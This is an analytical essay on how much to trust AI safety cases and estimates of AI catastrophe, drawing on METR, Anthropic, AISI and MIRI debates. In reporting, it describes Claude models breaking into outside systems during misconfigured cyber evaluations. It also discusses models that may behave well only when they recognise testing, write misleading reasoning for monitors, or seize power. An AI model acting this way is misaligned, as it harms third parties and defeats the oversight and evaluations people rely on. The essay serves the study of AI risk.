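Tests can support the claim that a model cannot do a dangerous task only if the model fails at something no harder. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one (METR 2026). METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the trend from earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and weaknesses such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success. These are reasonable grounds for "probably", but they are much weaker evidence than a clear failure on a well-chosen test.

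METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risk of its models automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Two of the reasons given in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) are that people's answers to surveys of the kind Anthropic used are hard to calibrate, and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Better tests of full automation would not have fixed this oversight, which resembles a missing branch in a fault tree.

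A case can also fail because of an assumption that nobody thought to test. In several cybersecurity evaluations, testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, and the models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of evaluations that also had internet access. Staff found the fourth in August while gathering material for METR.

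Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Automated checks flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small sample for testing a search method. A method that catches only 80% of incidents would find all four 41% of the time. All four also occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they are better evidence of one shared fault than of four separate failures.

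### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic does not know about, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how Anthropic trained the new models, and an assessment of how they behave. Taken separately, these support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

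Together the four could justify the stronger claim, but they may share a weakness. A model that recognises when people are testing it could behave well in the assessment, and an earlier model that did the same could have made the company's past experience look better than it was. Anthropic lists models' awareness of testing among the limitations of its argument, along with hidden abilities and sudden changes as models grow.

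Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

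Suppose Anthropic's method reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 50% of the time when it is higher. A report of "low" then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by 1.9.

The review was fairly short and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions while the company was checking it. A critical finding published under those terms is more credible than a favourable one would have been.

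Their position is consistent. Suppose someone has only 50% confidence in the safety case from the earlier example, but puts the fallback probability at 0.5% because the model can't do much damage. The overall risk is then 0.3%, about half the original answer, despite the lower confidence. If the next model is more capable and the fallback probability rises to 5%, the overall risk is 2.6% at the same confidence. The first model's limited ability hid the weakness of the rest of the argument, much as the Nimrod's long record hid the weakness of its safety case.

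METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict in November. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Its reason for agreeing that the risk was low is itself an inability argument, so it has to be checked again for each new model.

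### How quickly an inability claim expires

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but by December two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

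Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute. So even the people who designed the test, who knew it best, were wrong about how long it would remain too hard for AI models.

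The conditions favoured the models because AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The results show what the models can do in a simulation, and a member of the public using them with safeguards on would get less help. The results do not contradict the finding about GPT-5.6 Sol. But the broader claim that OpenAI's models could not do this no longer holds, and anyone who had based a safety case on it would have needed a new one.

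Other tests suggest a large but less complete change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the share of challenges each model solved on real software and hardware.

| Level of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models failed every Elite challenge, so a narrow inability claim still held. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels didn't match how difficult the challenges were for the model. A developer who used these labels to judge how far a model was from a dangerous ability could easily be misled.

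Expiry can be added to the formula. Suppose the 90% confidence in the earlier example applies to all of a company's models, and each month there is a 5% chance that a new model or a new way of using one undermines the case. After eight months, the time from April to December, confidence falls to

0.9 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 60%

and the overall risk rises from 0.59% to about 2.1%. The 5% is a guess, and a case limited to one unchanging model would age more slowly. It would still age, because people find better tools and instructions for old models.

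### Earning a smaller discount

OpenAI no longer relies on the argument that its most capable cyber models lack the ability to do serious harm. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" but not "Critical", its top level. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating, and AISI considers its own results consistent with one. Treating a model as dangerous unless tests rule it out is a sound response to weak evidence of inability, because the company no longer has to know exactly what the model can't do.

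The company then has to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI reports that it monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does, including its written reasoning, and that a model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. It also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. These measures can lower the fallback probability if they still work when the company has misjudged the model. But testing against known jailbreaks gives limited assurance about new ones, and a model that can deceive an alignment evaluation may also write misleading reasoning for the monitor.

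Anthropic lists its argument's main limitations and has raised its own risk rating, which is some evidence that the rating responds to what the company finds. It says it withholds some evidence because publication could speed up other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers can lower their discount because METR saw the evidence, but the redactions prevent them from checking METR's interpretation.

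In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can judge both the evidence and the evaluators. Precise claims would also let readers track how often such claims fail. If 29 independent safety claims all held up, a reader could be 95% confident that such claims fail less than 10% of the time. The same confidence in a failure rate below 1% would require about 300 claims, all of which held up. Companies don't yet publish enough independent claims for that, and claims about successive versions of one model would hardly be independent.

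Developers can get evidence sooner by testing their own methods. They could train some models to hide a dangerous ability and ask a team to identify them without being told which they are. If the team missed two in ten, a clean result on a new model would at most multiply the odds that it is safe by five. Real problems might be harder to find than planted ones, so the true limit could be lower.

A wide margin also justifies a smaller discount, as it does for new rockets. A model that can't complete the early stages of an attack, even with expert help and extra training, is less likely to prove dangerous than one that fails only at the last stage. The margin should last as long as the company intends to rely on the case. The case should list the events that would end that period early, such as a new model, better tools or a success on a test that earlier models always failed.

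## Discounting confident estimates of AI catastrophe

Some people put the chance that AI will kill everyone, or permanently take power away from humanity, below 0.01%, while others put it at about 99%. Both figures come mainly from long verbal arguments about an event with no precedent, so a reader should apply the same formula to both. The formula affects them differently, because when the stated risk is tiny, nearly all of the answer comes from the fallback probability.

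### The argument for near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the best-known case for a very high figure in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They reward good behaviour in training, and many sets of drives can produce the same behaviour. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red may care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks.
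2. As the AI becomes more intelligent, it finds new ways to satisfy those drives, and they lead it away from what its developers wanted. Evolution favoured people who left descendants and gave them a desire for sex, but people then invented contraception.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.
4. A superintelligence that wanted people out of the way would succeed, much as a top chess program beats any human, even if nobody can predict its moves.
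5. Developers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to take over. Methods that work on weak systems may fail on a strong one, and nobody would survive to try again.

Most of the confidence comes from the claims about training and about trial and error. Many people who reject the conclusion accept that a superintelligence with hostile goals would probably win. To reach a probability near 99%, a reader must also believe that training almost never produces goals people could live with, and that almost nothing developers learn from weaker systems will apply to a superintelligence.

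The conclusion depends on somebody building superintelligence with something like present methods. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know whether anyone will, and that they hope for a global ban. He guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment, though Yudkowsky avoids giving such numbers. A person could accept that 99%, think the world has an even chance of stopping in time, and put the overall risk at about 50%.

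Several reviewers found too little evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, called its thesis an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that it relies on parables and analogies, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thought the main issues were still open. Harms replied that the book is a short introduction for the public, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions without finding any. He thought a non-expert who finishes the book as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares has made a mistake.

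The earlier limit on how far an argument can shift the odds supports Harms's last point. A reader who moves from 10% to 99% has multiplied the odds by 891. To justify that, an equally convincing book would need to have less than about a one in 900 chance of appearing if its conclusion were false. MIRI's failed search is further evidence, but outsiders can't easily judge it. It suggests the problem is hard, but a small group may have looked in the wrong places.

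### A critique in five stages

*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a January 2026 review by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, puts the probability of catastrophe at 2.6%. The reviewer lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe and estimates the probability of each, assuming the ones before it have failed.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance of catastrophe remaining |
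|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the technology down | 60% | 3.2% |
| Superintelligence can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the comparison with evolution is weak, because developers can deliberately train an AI for unusual situations and penalise hostile behaviour directly, while evolution could not prepare humans for contraception. He also points out that today's models are mostly friendly and don't plan takeovers in their written reasoning. He still considers a 2.6% risk insanely high, and adds roughly 8% for other ways people could use AI to cause extinction or a permanent loss of power.

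Harms answers that current models look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much damage. Training on human approval teaches a model to tell people what they want to hear, and if slaveholders had done the training, it would have learned to defend slavery. He also accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy. For instance, the third stage includes more reinforcement learning (training by reward), although anyone who has reached that stage must assume that such training has already failed. The fourth stage requires people to notice a frightening incident, agree to act, win, and keep the ban in place. Harms expects governments to respond by racing to build their own systems.

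The objection about counting the same hope twice greatly affects the final risk estimate. If the failure of ordinary training lowers the chance that better methods work from 70% to 30%, the final risk rises from 2.6% to 6%. If the chance of a successful shutdown also falls to 30%, the risk reaches about 11%. Nobody can say that 30% is right, but some reduction seems reasonable, because whatever made ordinary training fail would probably make the other methods harder too.

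Part of the gap between 2.6% and 99% comes from comparing different events. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what happens if somebody builds superintelligence and nobody stops it. Without the two stages in which people refrain from building it or shut it down, Bentham's Bulldog's figures give

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 7.2%

Even if superintelligence were certain to win a conflict, the estimate would rise only to 9%. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about whether developers can give an AI acceptable goals. Harms suggests merging the stages into two: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether it goes well if they do. This avoids much of the double counting but makes it harder to find out why two people disagree.

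### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most influential earlier estimate of this type in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He assigned a probability to each of six premises, again assuming that the ones before it were true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI with advanced abilities that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
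| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave his six premises yields about 5%. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. A reader who now treats the first two premises as settled, and keeps his probabilities for the other four, also gets about 10%.

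Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own estimates, which ranged from far below 0.01% to more than 75%. Soares, whose estimate was at the high end, objected that the format lowers estimates because it multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go wrong and ignores how many things must go right for humanity to keep control. The shared list of premises helped show where the reviewers disagreed but did little to reduce their disagreement.

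### How low an estimate can go

In 2015 Scott Alexander responded to people who put the chance of dangerous AI this century at one in a million or less. He cited experiments in which people who claimed that level of certainty about true-or-false trivia questions were wrong about 5% of the time, or 50,000 times as often as they should have been. To justify such confidence about AI, he argued, someone would have to fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace* with similar predictions about technology and make about one mistake.

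The trivia results probably exaggerate the problem, because experimenters often pick questions that mislead people. Alexander's stronger argument is that anyone who gives an event a tiny probability must give every route to it a probability at least as small. If there is a 10% chance that most of the difficulty of building a mind lies in reaching the level of a rat, and a 10% chance that researchers get that far this century, those two guesses alone imply about a 1% chance of human-level AI. Few people who put the chance at one in a million have considered this route, let alone ruled it out.

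The same reasoning applies to catastrophe itself. If an argument for safety has even a 1% chance of being flawed, the overall risk can be one in a million only if the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is below one in 10,000.

There are better arguments for figures that are low but less extreme. One is that extinction is hard to bring about. An AI might need experiments that it can't hide, and there may be no cheap technology that kills everybody. Bentham's Bulldog notes that the mathematician John von Neumann could not have taken over the world despite his exceptional intelligence. Harms replies that an AI could copy itself, earn money, hire people and operate machines, so intelligence would not be its only advantage. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has put the risk below 0.01%, partly because he thinks intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate and expects developers to build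 in firm limits. He could well be right, but a figure that low leaves almost no room for error in his argument.

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that AI catastrophe is only one of many distant possibilities, so a detailed description of it should not impress anyone. In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander puts the probability of catastrophe at 33% and rejects the idea that great uncertainty means things will be fine. Cowen's point is a good reason to distrust a particular story about how AI kills everyone, but a weaker reason to dismiss the whole category, which also includes routes nobody has described.

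Another way to get a low figure is to change how one averages. Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% and argues that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. He thinks ordinary averages mislead when opinions about each step of an argument span several orders of magnitude. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, commenters questioned his use of the geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates and takes a root. If two equally credible models give risks of 0.1% and 40%, their geometric mean is

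√(0.001 × 0.4) = 2%

while their ordinary average is 20%. A geometric mean can be a sensible way to summarise a group's opinions. But a person who thinks that one of the two models is correct, and can't tell which, faces a risk of 20%. Bates may well be right that most plausible models give low risks, yet the few that give high ones still account for most of the danger.

This also makes low estimates easier to raise than to lower. Bentham's Bulldog imagines someone who starts with an estimate of 1% and then becomes less sure of it, assigning a 90% probability to a 1% risk, 8% to no risk and 2% to a 30% risk. The average rises to 1.5%, even though the person thinks no risk is four times as likely as a 30% risk.

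### What experts and forecasters believe

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Some researchers were instead asked about the chance of this happening because people couldn't control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, though it should have been no higher than 5% because the event is narrower. The means were 14% to 19%, well above the medians, because a minority gave very high figures.

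In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave it 3%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Participants spent months exchanging arguments and could earn money for persuading others, but the gap barely narrowed.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people it had picked because they disagreed. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptical group put it at about 0.12%. When well-informed people disagree this much, at least one group has serious errors in its reasoning or its starting assumptions. A reader can't easily tell which,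 because accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions hardly correlated with views on extinction, and both groups had underestimated AI progress.

None of these figures is a neutral average of what experts know. Researchers who build AI may not have studied the arguments about catastrophe, while specialists in AI risk may have entered the field because they were already worried. The surveys and panels are also two to four years old, which is a long time in AI.

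### Applying the discount at both ends

Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 98%. A reader thinks it 60% likely to be sound and would put the chance at 10% if it were flawed. The overall probability is

(0.6 × 0.98) + (0.4 × 0.10) ≈ 63%

Now suppose another argument puts the chance at 0.1%, and its reader thinks it 80% likely to be sound, with the same fallback. The overall probability is

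(0.8 × 0.001) + (0.2 × 0.10) ≈ 2%

Discounting has lowered the high estimate by a third and raised the low one twentyfold, to 2%. About 96% of that 2% comes from the fallback. The next table varies the fallback and adds a reader who thinks the argument for catastrophe has only a 10% chance of being sound.

| Fallback probability | 98% estimate, 60% likely to be sound | 98% estimate, 10% likely to be sound | 0.1% estimate, 80% likely to be sound |
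|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 59% | 9.8% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 59% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 63% | 19% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 71% | 37% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 79% | 55% | 10% |

The fallback almost entirely determines the result for the low estimate, which changes by a factor of more than 100 across the table. For the high estimate, confidence in the argument matters more. If a reader gives the argument a 60% chance of being sound, their final estimate can't go below 59%, whatever the fallback. But 60% is a lot of confidence in an argument with several disputed steps about a machine that nobody has built. If the reader gives the argument only a 10% chance of being sound, a fallback of 10% or higher supplies about half or more of the final estimate.

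One person can't hold both of the original views. If the arguments concern the same event and draw on the same evidence, they can't both be sound, so 60% for one leaves at most 40% for the other. A consistent reader might give the argument for catastrophe a 10% chance of being sound, the argument for safety 50%, and the possibility that both are flawed 40%. With a 10% chance of catastrophe if both are flawed, the total is

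(0.1 × 0.98) + (0.5 × 0.001) + (0.4 × 0.10) ≈ 14%

This reader needs a different fallback probability for each argument. If the argument for catastrophe fails, the argument for safety may still be right, and the chance of catastrophe is 4.5%. If the argument for safety fails, the argument for catastrophe may be right, and the chance is about 28%. People who discount a safety argument often forget to include the opposing argument in their fallback, so their estimate of the chance of catastrophe is too low.

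### Candidates for the fallback

In *The statement "IABIED" is true*, Kendiukhov (2025) points out that the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book could be true even if most of their arguments fail. How likely that is depends on what a reader would believe without those arguments, which people usually estimate from past cases.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) collects several classes of past cases that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to. Its results for extinction within 50 years are as follows.

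| Class of cases | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Damage from AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Species that met a far more capable new species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

Across all his classes and methods, his starting estimates for extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six. He describes the exercise as rough, and choosing the cases and weights involves a lot of judgement.

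Estimates based on known extinction threats, such as asteroids, are the lowest, but an asteroid doesn't look for ways around people's defences, as an AI might. The damage from AI so far is no better a guide. titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

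New dominant species come closer to the feared mechanism, and many large animals died out soon after humans reached their territory, but those animals did not design humans and could not test or retrain them. The average for this class also depends on the method, because the geometric mean is 0.5%, about a thirteenth of the ordinary average. Across all his classes, Freitas-Groff gets a much higher figure for losing control than for extinction. He estimates that AI would come to control 16% to 26% of the resources now available to people, so a reader has to decide whether the fallback describes extinction or loss of control.

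Earlier inventions seem the most natural class, but no invention has ever caused human extinction, so the estimate comes from a rule for cases with no failures. Freitas-Groff uses a standard starting assumption that gives, after n harmless cases,

0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

Seven harmless inventions give a risk estimate of about 6%, and 80 give 0.6%. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how many inventions count as threatening. By the same rule, an estimate of one in a million would require about 500,000 harmless inventions.

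Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) reviews past predictions of catastrophe. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. Later generations expected civilisation to be ended by radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter or a planet too hot to live on. Civilisation has survived, and Palladium concludes that people want such prophecies far more often than real apocalypses occur. The pattern began after the First World War, which suggests that a prediction's popularity depends partly on the public mood.

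This record is good evidence that intelligent people can find a false prediction of doom convincing, but it is a flawed measure of how often such predictions are false. Nuclear winter was forecast to follow a large nuclear war, which hasn't happened, so the forecast is untested, as are forecasts of what would happen if someone built superintelligence. Pollution eased partly because wealthy countries responded with new rules and equipment. A list of famous false alarms also leaves out warnings that proved right, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol, though these concerned much smaller disasters. And no such record could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

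The more confident a warning was, the more its failure should count against the person who gave it. Suppose someone says that each new generation of AI has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a listener thinks this claim is as likely to be true as the claim that there is no risk. After three safe generations, the listener should still give the warning a 48.5% chance of being true. If the warning had put the risk at 98% per generation, the listener should now give it almost no chance of being true.

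Expert averages are a convenient fallback, but they already reflect the arguments a reader is trying to set aside. Many researchers who put the risk at 5% have heard a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's case and given it some weight, so a reader who falls back on their 5% when discounting that case counts it twice.

For extinction, a fallback of roughly 1% to 10% is easier to defend than one outside that range, since the comparisons with inventions and species both support it and neither is close enough to justify a narrower range. With that fallback, the 0.1% estimate in the example becomes 0.3% to 2.1%. A reader who prefers a fallback of 0.01% needs a reason to think AI is more like an asteroid than like a new species or a powerful invention. Hardly any of these classes support a fallback of 50%, so defending that figure requires an argument that holds even if the main one fails.

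### Whether governments should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, cite the spread of estimates as a reason to leave them out of policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a trustworthy probability must come from a record of similar events or from a well-tested theory, as it does for an asteroid impact. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so the published figures are personal judgements that look like measurements. Nobody can check how well a forecaster predicts an event that would happen only once.

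Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. She sees forecasts as one tool among others, such as scenario planning. This is a good argument for forecasting AI progress, but the 2022 tournament gives little reason to think that people who do that well can also forecast extinction. A better reply is that the objection also applies to confident reassurance, since nobody can be sure that strict rules are unnecessary if the risk can't be estimated.

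Yudkowsky also dislikes the numbers, but for other reasons. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he thinks that a single figure hides people's assumptions about what the world will do, that people with the same figure may hold completely different theories, and that most people lack the training to express such beliefs as numbers. He would instead ask people for the smallest policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters replied that this question also leaves things undefined, such as whose policy it means and how much remaining risk counts as prevention. Some also defended numbers because they let people check whether their beliefs are consistent, as with the reader above who could not trust both arguments.

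Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but wants analysts to express uncertainty in other ways too. A range is one simple option. If the fallback could be anything from one in 10,000 to one in six, the low estimate in the example becomes 0.08% to 3.4%, and the high one 59% to 65%. The ranges show officials that the low estimate depends on the fallback and the high one on trust in the argument, which a single figure for each would hide.

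Some decisions don't need a narrower range. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* makes a minimal case for acting on credible risks of extinction or loss of control. The only estimate it needs is that superintelligence has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, list measures that people with very different forecasts can support. These include independent audits, openness by developers, keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, and preventing AI from improving itself without monitoring.

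Audits and monitoring are worth their cost whether the risk is 2% or 63%. The case for a worldwide ban on superintelligence depends more on the estimate, because a ban would also give up whatever good the technology might do. A government considering a ban has to judge roughly how large the risk is, even if it never writes down a number.
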